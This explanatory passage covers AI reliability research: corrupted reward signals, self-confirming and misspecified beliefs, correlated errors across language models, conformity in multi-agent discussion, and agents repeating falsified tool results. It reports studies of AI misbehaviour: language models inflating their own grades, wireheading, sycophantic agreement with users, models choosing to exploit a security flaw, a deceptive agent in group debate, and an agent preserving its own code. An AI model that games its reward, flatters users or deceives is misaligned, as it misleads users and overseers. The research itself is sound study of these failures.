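Their first theorem is that if every corruption function is possible, every policy, or rule for choosing actions, has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so it behaves identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds must then add up to 1 per step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other.

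Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. These rewards may be accurate, or the true rewards may be reversed, with baking worth 1 and showering 0. If the robot spends a share f of its time in the shower and the rest baking, it loses 1 − f per step in the first case and f in the second. At least one of these losses is 0.5 or more, and the worst possible policy loses 1. The robot minimizes its worst-case loss by splitting its time equally, which it could do without observing any rewards.

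### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Designers can usually rule out some kinds of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues studied a much easier problem. They assumed that at most q states are corrupt, and that the designers may know some states to be safe. They also assumed that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that at least half of the risky states have a high true reward, of 0.5 or more.

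They considered two agents that learn by Bayes' rule. One maximises the observed reward. The other maximises the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. Like the improved thermometer program, this second agent allows for a fault, so if it concludes that the shower's reward is probably false, it stays out of the shower.

Both agents can still fail almost completely. Everitt and colleagues prove that for n risky states, there are sets of possible worlds in which each agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where 1 would mean losing everything. This limit is 0.83 for six states and 0.99 for a hundred.

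Suppose there are six states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the evidence-using agent settles on the state it expects to have the highest true reward, for example the one with an observed reward of 1. It would observe the same rewards in a world where that state's true reward is 1/6 and the true reward of the state observed as 1/6 is 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, but the agent stays in the wrong one indefinitely and gets 5/6 less reward at every step than it would in the best state.

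Visiting a state more often doesn't help, because the agent can learn the state's reward only while it is there, and the same fault is present each time. The thermometer program could catch some faults because it knew roughly what temperatures to expect, but this agent has no independent information about what a state's reward should be.

The theorem concerns the worst case. If the agent's prior probabilities are accurate, its choice is the best one on average given what it can observe, but good average performance does not protect it in an unlucky world. The theorem applies to almost every prior. It does not apply to some priors that treat the states so evenly that the agent never prefers one.

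An agent can limit the damage by picking at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Everitt and colleagues also studied this kind of agent, which they call "quantilising". Under the same easy conditions, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. They tested the idea on a small grid with four good tiles that each gave a reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents had similar observed rewards but true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. Their results varied widely between runs, as expected when a random pick among the five tiles lands on the corrupt one a fifth of the time. With only one good tile, the quantilising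 agents' average true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38.

### When an agent can learn the true reward

The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another state. The household robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. The short circuit affects the robot's reward signal only in the shower, so it would not change the person's answer. Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement decoupled reinforcement learning.

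They prove that the agent can learn every state's true reward in a finite expected time if each reward meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe it from a state that the designers know to be safe.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q states, when at most q states are corrupt.

In a safe state, the agent accepts what it observes. In the other case, at most q of the observations are wrong and more than q are right, so the correct observations, which all agree, outnumber the wrong ones. Three viewpoints are therefore enough if one state may be corrupt. Under these conditions, the average regret of the evidence-using agent that failed earlier falls to zero over time.

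Their two-state example shows how much the extra viewpoints help. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can falsify anything the agent observes while in that state. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, and a question mark means the agent cannot observe the reward.

| What the agent can observe | From state 1 | From state 2 | True rewards still possible |
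|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards from either state | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Only the reward of the state it is in | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

In the first row, both states give the same pair, which must be the true one because the agent knows that the states cannot both be corrupt. In the second row, the true pair could be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is. The agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both to be corrupt.

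The example works with two viewpoints because they happen to agree, although the general condition requires more than two when q is 1. If state 1 had given (0, 1) and state 2 had given (1, 1), the agent would know that one of them was corrupt but not which. A third viewpoint guarantees an answer whatever the agent observes.

The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent can reach all of them, and that it always knows which state it is in. It also assumes that the corruption in each state stays the same over time and that the agent cannot change it. The delusion box violates this last assumption, and Everitt and colleagues list that case as an open question. The designers must also know q, and a common-cause error can corrupt more states at once than they allowed for.

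Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet the conditions unless there is no corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues think two alternatives realistically can. In one, people evaluate situations while the agent is back in a safe laboratory. In the other, the agent learns what people value from stories, which it can find in many places. The researchers are less optimistic about agents that infer people's goals by watching them act, since such an agent mostly learns about states close to the one it is in. If it misperceives people's actions there, it may have no other viewpoint for comparison.

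### What later work has added

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna later used causal diagrams to identify when an agent gains by tampering with its reward process, and which designs remove that incentive. In one such design, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with a more generous one. The function can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are false. Metoyer notes in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) that Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the inputs as a separate problem.

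Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a condition under which manipulating the reward is always better than doing the task. Rewards run from 0 to 1. One action always produces an observed reward of 1, and task actions produce at most r on average, where r is less than 1. If the manipulating action is available in every state, it is better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent values future rewards. An agent that always manipulates gets the maximum reward at every step, so an agent that spends a step on the task loses reward that it can't make up later. The condition doesn't account for penalties for manipulation or the chance that someone blocks it.

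One test of this idea used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were trained to do tasks and grade their own answers. Some models were rewarded according to their own grades, and others according to an outside score. On one-sentence news summaries, the models' grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. More than half of the inflation therefore occurred even when a high grade earned nothing, and only the remaining 0.37 or so is evidence that control over the reward inflated the grades further.

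Metoyer found that an agent can fail this way even when abandoning the task is not the best strategy. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world. They also received a reward for satisfying artificial needs, and some could satisfy those needs directly by pressing a button. The total reward from the needs could never exceed 0.75 per attempt. Metoyer calculated that in all 200 sampled layouts, some way of solving the task gave more reward than any strategy that left it unsolved. Yet agents trained with the button learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the button ended up acting almost at random, which suggests that it disrupted their learning. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned to solve the task in every run of one version of the experiment. Agents that are still learning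 can therefore fail even when a proof shows that an ideal agent would not.

### Errors that prevent their own correction

An agent can also keep a false belief even when every observation it receives is accurate. This self-confirming error happens when the belief leads the agent to avoid the only action that would produce evidence against the belief.

Suppose an agent answers each question with one of two search tools, then learns whether its answer was right. Tool A is right 70% of the time, and the agent has this figure from the start. Tool B is right 90% of the time, but the agent has to learn this from experience. It starts as if B had already answered three of four questions correctly, which gives an estimate of 75%. The agent always uses the tool with the higher estimate, so it begins with B.

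If B's first answer is wrong, the estimate drops to 3 out of 5, or 60%. The agent switches to A, and because it learns about B only by using it, the estimate never changes again. If the first answer is right and the second is wrong, the estimate is 4 out of 6, or 67%, and the agent also switches. The chance of at least one wrong answer in the first two is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In those cases, the agent gives up the better tool within two answers and then gets 20 more answers wrong in every hundred than it would have with B.

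The agent has calculated its estimates correctly, and both tools have worked as they normally do. After B's initial failure, two right answers from B would bring the agent's estimate for it back to 5 out of 7, or 71%, and the agent would start using B again. But the agent has stopped using B, so it never collects those answers. More experience with A doesn't help, because A's results contain no information about B.

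The agent could fix this problem by experimenting regularly, for example by using B for one question in twenty, whatever its current estimate. If B really were right only 60% of the time, the agent would get one extra answer wrong in every 200 questions. Experimenting is much riskier when a single failure could cause serious harm. A building-control program should not open a gas valve to test its belief that the valve is dangerous, and would need some other source of evidence.

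Ring and Orseau describe the extreme case of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. In their example, one action causes the environment to delete the code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent assigns this outcome a high enough probability, it never tries the action again, so it cannot discover whether the environment has since changed and made the action harmless.

### When the agent's model excludes the truth

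The agent with two search tools could have learned the truth, because a 90% success rate was among the possibilities it considered. A model is misspecified when none of the possibilities it allows matches the real world. More data can then lead the agent to the best of those possibilities, but it will still be wrong.

To define this exactly, let Q(y | a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, and let Q_θ(y | a) be the probability under the agent's model when its adjustable parameters have the values θ. The model is misspecified if no θ brings Q_θ arbitrarily close to Q for all actions. One measure of the mismatch for an action is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

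D(a, θ) = Σ Q(y | a) ln [Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a)]

The sum runs over all outcomes. It is zero when the model's probabilities are right and grows as they get worse. An agent that learns from a large amount of data ends up with the θ that has the smallest average divergence, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. The agent's beliefs therefore depend on its actions.

The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo used this idea to define a new kind of equilibrium in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). For a single agent, an action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it looks best under the beliefs that best fit the data the action produces. The agent then has no reason to change its action or its beliefs. If the model is correctly specified, the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, as with the agent that stays with tool A. If the model is misspecified, the agent can also be wrong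 about the actions it does take.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's example, an assistant either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the mistake, and the user then approves or does not. The assistant's model has only one parameter, θ, which is the probability that agreeing earns approval. The model sets the probability that correcting earns approval to 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which users usually approve of both.

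Suppose users approve 60% of the time when the assistant agrees and 80% of the time when it corrects them. If it always agrees, the best fit is θ = 0.6, which implies that correcting would earn approval only 40% of the time, so the assistant keeps agreeing. If it always corrects, the best fit is θ = 0.2, and it keeps correcting. Both actions are Berk-Nash equilibria, although correcting earns approval more often.

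Occasional experiments may not be enough to escape. If the assistant agrees in 80% of cases and corrects in 20%, the best fit is

θ = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.52

Agreeing still looks slightly better, at 52% against 48%. Both figures are wrong, even though the assistant has plenty of data on both actions. It would have to correct users more than a quarter of the time before correcting looked better.

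If users rarely approve of either action, the assistant keeps switching between them. For example, if users approve of agreement 30% of the time and of corrections 40% of the time, a period of agreeing gives θ = 0.3, which makes correcting look better, and a period of correcting gives θ = 0.6, which makes agreeing look better. Xu and colleagues prove that correcting is the only behaviour that can last for an agent with this model if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent with an accurate model would need only a higher approval rate for correcting than for agreeing.

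### Tests on language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They put each model's last ten choices and rewards in its prompt, without training it further, and treated the resulting changes in behaviour as changes in belief.

In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between "AGREE" and "CORRECT". The researchers prompted the model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check its history for what earned rewards. They tried a ten-by-ten grid of reward probabilities for the two actions, ran ten trials of 50 steps for each combination, and measured the model's choices near the end.

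The results broadly matched the theory. All six models almost always corrected the user when correcting was the only action that usually earned a reward, and mostly agreed when agreeing was. When both actions usually earned rewards, their behavior varied much more, and some runs settled on agreeing. The models switched between actions most often when both rarely earned rewards.

These results do not show that the models had the one-parameter belief in the theory, because the researchers did not measure any beliefs. They assumed that the models already confused user satisfaction with agreement. A much simpler rule, repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure, would produce a similar pattern. An agent following that rule would also switch most often when rewards were rare and mostly choose whichever action was usually rewarded. To separate the explanations, researchers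 could ask the models to predict the reward for each action and compare those predictions with the theory.

The other experiment offered a choice between reporting a security flaw for a certain 10 points and exploiting it for 100 points, with a loss of 100 if the model was caught. If the probability of being caught is p, exploiting is worth 100(1 − p) − 100p, which equals 10 when p is 0.45. The researchers varied the true probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used three prompts to give the models different beliefs about it:

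| Belief in the prompt | Behaviour near the end of the trials |
|---|---|
| Risk is below 10% | Almost always exploited, even when the risk approached 100% |
| Risk is above 90% | Almost never exploited, even when the risk was zero |
| Risk is the observed frequency, but always between 10% and 60% | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often continued above 45% |

The first two results largely reflect the instructions. The overconfident prompt also included an instruction to rarely update the belief, "even after failures", so the model's persistence doesn't show that it was unable to learn. The pessimistic prompt made safety the model's highest priority, which changed its goal as well as its belief. The third result is more informative, but the short history may have contributed to it, because after a model has reported ten times in a row, its prompt no longer contains any record of being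 caught.

Xu and colleagues draw much broader conclusions, calling common failures of language models "structural necessities" and arguing that robust safety requires designing an agent's beliefs. Their theorems apply to agents with particular simple models, and their experiments show how six language models behaved in two artificial games with two options each. They extend the theory to hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, by relabelling the actions in the sycophancy model. They did not test hallucination separately, or test whether the same patterns arise when training changes a model's weights.

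They recommend building agents that cannot believe a dangerous action is safe, for example by setting a fixed minimum for their risk estimates. Such an agent avoids the action regardless of the evidence, which may be what its designers want if the action is always unacceptable. But the agent gives zero probability to any risk below the minimum, so it cannot correct its estimate if the designers set the minimum too high. In the experiment, the pessimistic models kept choosing 10 points over 100 even when there was no risk of being caught.

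## When several sources share the same false belief

A designer who doubts one source can consult several and take the majority answer. This helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one source doesn't make the same error more likely in the others.

Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

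0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

Now add a common cause. In 5% of cases, all three sources repeat the same falsehood, perhaps because they have all read the same mistaken web page. To keep each source at 90% overall, it must be right in a = 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%, of the remaining cases. If errors are independent in those cases, the majority is right with probability

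0.95 × [a³ + 3a²(1 − a)] ≈ 0.95 × 0.992 ≈ 0.942

Adding sources brings the part in brackets closer to 1, but the factor of 0.95 doesn't change, so the majority can't be right more than 95% of the time.

| Number of sources | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 5% shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 99.97% | just under 95% |

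Testing the sources one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each scores 90% either way.

The shared error also makes a unanimous answer weaker evidence. If the errors are independent, three matching answers favour the claim by 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1. With the shared error, the likelihood ratio is only about 16 to 1, not much better than the 9 to 1 from a single source. Ten matching answers are weaker evidence than three, at about 11 to 1, because ten sources answering independently often include one that is wrong. From 55 sources on, a unanimous answer is more likely to be the shared falsehood than the truth.

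### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which concerns groups that vote between two answers. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, larger groups are more reliable, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury theorems*, a survey of such results, calls these conclusions the "growing-reliability thesis" and the "infallibility thesis". The middle column of the table is consistent with both, and the right-hand column drops the assumption of independence.

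One could try to restore independence by separating the cases with the common cause from those without it. In the 95% of cases without it, the sources are independent and competent, so the theorem applies. In the other 5%, every source is certain to be wrong, so adding sources only enlarges the majority that holds the false belief.

Some dependence between sources is harmless. Suppose that each source copies one leader with probability c and otherwise answers independently, and that independent answers, including the leader's, are right 90% of the time. When the leader is wrong, another source is right with probability 0.9(1 − c). If c is below 4/9, this probability is above one half, and a large group will outvote the leader. If c is 0.5, the probability falls to 0.45, and a large group repeats nearly every mistake the leader makes.

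Agreement among sources is unreliable when one cause can control a majority of them. Everitt and colleagues require more than 2q viewpoints to prevent this. In a group of three, two sources that fail together are already a majority, as happened on an aircraft when two frozen sensors agreed.

### Copying against one's own evidence

Agents may have good reason to copy one another. In an information cascade, agents choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. After a few matching choices, it becomes rational for the next agent to ignore its own evidence and copy the earlier choices.

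Suppose someone secretly picks urn A or urn B with equal probability. Each agent draws a ball from it, looks at the ball privately, puts it back and announces a guess about which urn was picked. A ball points to the correct urn two times in three, and an agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own ball. In the sequence below, the correct urn is B, but the first two balls point to A.

| Agent | Own ball points to | Earlier balls the agent can infer | Announced guess |
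|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | A |
| 2 | A | One for A | A |
| 3 | B | Two for A | A |
| 4 | B | Two for A | A |

Agent 3 has worked out that two balls point to A and one to B, so it correctly calculates odds of 2 to 1 for A. It would have announced A whatever it drew, so agent 4 learns nothing from its guess. Agent 4 is in the same position as agent 3, and so is every later agent, so a hundred matching announcements would provide only as much evidence as two balls.

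The first two balls are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. A fifth of groups therefore eventually settle on the wrong urn. If 101 agents voted on their own balls without hearing any guesses, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports an experiment in which people each drew privately from a hidden urn, then took turns predicting which of two urns it was. They earned money for correct predictions. In most of the rounds where it was rational to follow the early predictions, cascades formed, and participants followed those predictions instead of their own evidence.

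A designer can avoid the problem in AI agents that work in sequence by collecting every answer before showing any of them to the agents, or by passing on the evidence itself. If agent 4 could see all the balls, it would count two that favor each urn.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Sources can also share errors without any contact with each other. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

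Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate reference program.

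The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

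In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, about half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with the program's limited precision. More than one programmer had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common course at one of them doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the specification was to blame, because earlier use had exposed its ambiguities. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They cautioned that they had tested only one small application. They concluded that voting can be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests,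 not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems with a total of 23 models and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one is sometimes enough.

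Writing the program in another language did little to prevent this. The researchers could compare failures in 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

They then simulated a vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily removes an error that only one program makes. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because two or more of their programs shared the same fault.

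### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

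| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing the models with random choice can overstate what they have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and two unrelated models might choose the same one. An error in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share a mistake. The figures therefore don't show that the models learned a falsehood from a common source. A vote fails in the same way whatever made the wrong option attractive, but it may be right if the answer key is wrong.

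The effect was even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the vote also gave weak models as much weight as strong ones.

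At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time, so the figure is poor evidence of such knowledge.

### Whether different models restore independence

Designers often respond by combining models from different companies, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this removes only a small part of the problem. After controlling for accuracy, they found that sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed when both were wrong by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing a basic architecture added another 8. Most of the agreement remained when the developers differed. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same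 answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so replacing weak models with stronger ones from several companies would not necessarily make their errors more independent.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to have high confidence scores. Requiring high confidence and agreement between models from different companies would not have caught these shared errors, though such a small set of questions is only weak evidence of how common they are.

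*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of mixing models more clearly. The researchers asked 12 models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three that mixed models achieved 44% of that expected gain, and groups of three from a single model achieved 27%. Neither share was higher for groups of five. Overall, average reliability was 88% for one program, 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

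Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, whatever the wrong output was, and left out very easy and very hard problems. Two strong models might rarely fail on the same question but still give the same wrong answer when they do.

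These experiments can't settle whether models trained on completely separate data would make independent errors, because they compare existing models, whose training data overlap to an unknown extent. Knight and Leveson's results with students suggest that separate training would not be enough if the problem makes a particular mistake likely. Separate training also wouldn't help if the mistake is in the input. Ten unrelated models that retrieve the same false maintenance record can all repeat it, and their agreement is not further evidence that the record is correct.

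### When models discuss the question first

A vote counts answers that the agents gave separately. If the agents discuss the question first, a correct minority can persuade the others, but a false answer can also spread.

In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents considered whether spiders tend to approach people. At first, four correctly said no and three said yes, with stated confidence between 55% and 63%. A majority vote at that point would have been correct. The agents then repeatedly saw a plausible but poorly supported explanation, that spiders move towards the nearest cover. After three rounds they had reached a false consensus, and one agent that had started with the right answer gave the wrong one with 80% confidence.

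Published experiments give conflicting results on whether discussion usually helps. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer with probability c, and if it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Otherwise, it states its own answer and may reconsider when it sees others disagree. The net correction rate γ measures how much reconsidering favours the correct answer over the wrong one.

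If nearly all the agents start out wrong, each round multiplies the small share who are right by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The term ca is the loss from agents who give in to the majority, and (1 − c)γ is the gain from agents who speak up. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires

c < γ / (γ + a)

In one simulation, a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, so discussion can overturn a nearly unanimous false belief only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If γ is zero or negative, reconsidering doesn't lead agents towards the truth, so being open about disagreement can't correct the false belief.

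Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models. In the main task, the agents had to pool private clues to find the answer. The researchers estimated each agent's private answer by asking it separately and telling it that nobody else would see the reply. They treat these replies as measurements, not as proof of what a model believes.

The advantage of discussion over voting shrank as withholding rose further above the calculated limit. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding. The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers forced agents always to state the majority's answer, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between models. Preventing all withholding improved the results of only one of the four models in that experiment, GPT-4o mini. The other three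 already gave much the same answers in public and in private, and had little advantage from discussion.

Models that reason before answering disagreed more openly, but they also adopted majority answers more readily and mostly shared evidence that supported their own answer. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more helpful. The agents could exchange only a recommended answer and at most one clue per round, so the results may not apply to agents that can argue at length.

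The number of dissenters also affects how often a model conforms. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), 12 models answered questions in the presence of seven peers. The table shows how often a model conformed to a wrong answer, by the number of allies, meaning peers who opposed that answer.

| Allies among the seven peers | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
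| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A single ally made the large models slightly less likely to conform but did not help the others. The small models largely stopped conforming only when their allies were in the majority, so adding one dissenting agent to a group of small models may do little to reduce conformity.

One dishonest agent can be enough to reverse the effect of discussion. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents each held part of the evidence. When all were honest, discussion raised the share of groups with a true majority by 10.8 percentage points. With one deceiver, discussion mainly turned undecided groups into groups with a false majority, whose share rose by 15.8 points. These figures exclude the deceiver's vote. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), which did not focus on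 deception, found a similar pattern. Groups did better when members switched to a majority answer that was better than their own, and worse when the majority answer was worse. A single switch could decide whether the group gained anything from discussion. An agent usually cannot tell which kind of switch it is making, so it is safer to record every agent's answer before discussion and compare the results before and after on questions with known answers.

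### Measuring shared errors

The same set of questions can show how much protection a second model gives. Suppose models A and B each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4. Suppose they are instead both wrong on 10, and give the same wrong answer on 6 of those.

Kim and colleagues' measure gives 6 out of 10, or 60%, which describes how similar the errors are when both models fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the 6 by the 30 questions on which at least one model is wrong, which gives 20%. This number is more useful for deciding whether to add the second model, because it shows how often the models would agree on a wrong answer instead of revealing an error by disagreeing. In this example, comparing the models would flag the other 24 questions, though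 it would not show which model was right.

The test questions need to resemble the cases where errors would matter. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed together even more often on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of the permitted size, than on ordinary ones. A test on easy cases would therefore make the sources look more independent than they are.

Rare shared errors are much harder to measure. If 200 representative questions reveal none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, which would limit any majority vote to 98.5% accuracy. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million questions. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when software must be reliable enough for life-critical use, experiments cannot establish that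 separately written programs fail independently. They add that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

All these measurements also need correct answers from somewhere else. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their own experiment would have missed a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program. When every source makes the same error, the votes look the same as they do on an easy question that every source gets right. Finding the error takes a check that does not depend on whatever misled the sources. For the five smoke detectors on one faulty control panel, that could mean sending a person to look at the room.

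## Experiments that give AI agents false tool results

When an agent has only one source for a fact, it has to decide whether to believe that source without comparing it with others. Researchers study this decision by giving an agent a task whose answer they know, replacing a correct tool result with a false one that triggers no error message, and checking whether the false content reaches the final answer.

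A user might ask an agent who the chancellor of Germany is. The agent searches the web, and the researchers edit the search results to name Olaf Scholz, who has left office. If the agent answers "Olaf Scholz", it has adopted the falsehood. If the same model names the right person without a search tool, the false result has also displaced a correct answer.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured an adoption rate and an override rate in 14 language models. The adoption rate is how often an agent that received false content from a tool repeats it in its final answer. The override rate is the same measure, limited to items the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

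### How the researchers altered the results

The models used web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that can summarise documents for the agent). The researchers first created plausible errors for each tool, then tried other kinds of error.

| Tool | Task | Plausible error | Other errors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | An outdated or easily confused answer, such as Olaf Scholz | The answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", or an invented name |
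| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | A main claim replaced by a false one | A false claim added to the true ones |
| Code executor | 300 arithmetic problems | Numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2 | Numbers wrong by a factor of about 2 to 100 |

For the web search, a language model rewrote the results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. In one altered summary, the paper that introduced the Transformer based its design on convolution instead of attention, the method it actually used. The code executor ran the agent's program correctly, but a script then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. The script also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

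Asking the same question again didn't help the agent. Every altered set of search results contained the false answer and left out the correct one, the sub-agent returned the same summary each time, and the executor applied the same factor to every run of a problem. The agent could have detected the executor's error by running a program that prints the number 1, which would have returned the factor itself, such as 1.3.

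### How often the agents repeated the errors

The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search, invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search, unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor, factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
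| Code executor, larger factor | 24.5% | 22.7% |

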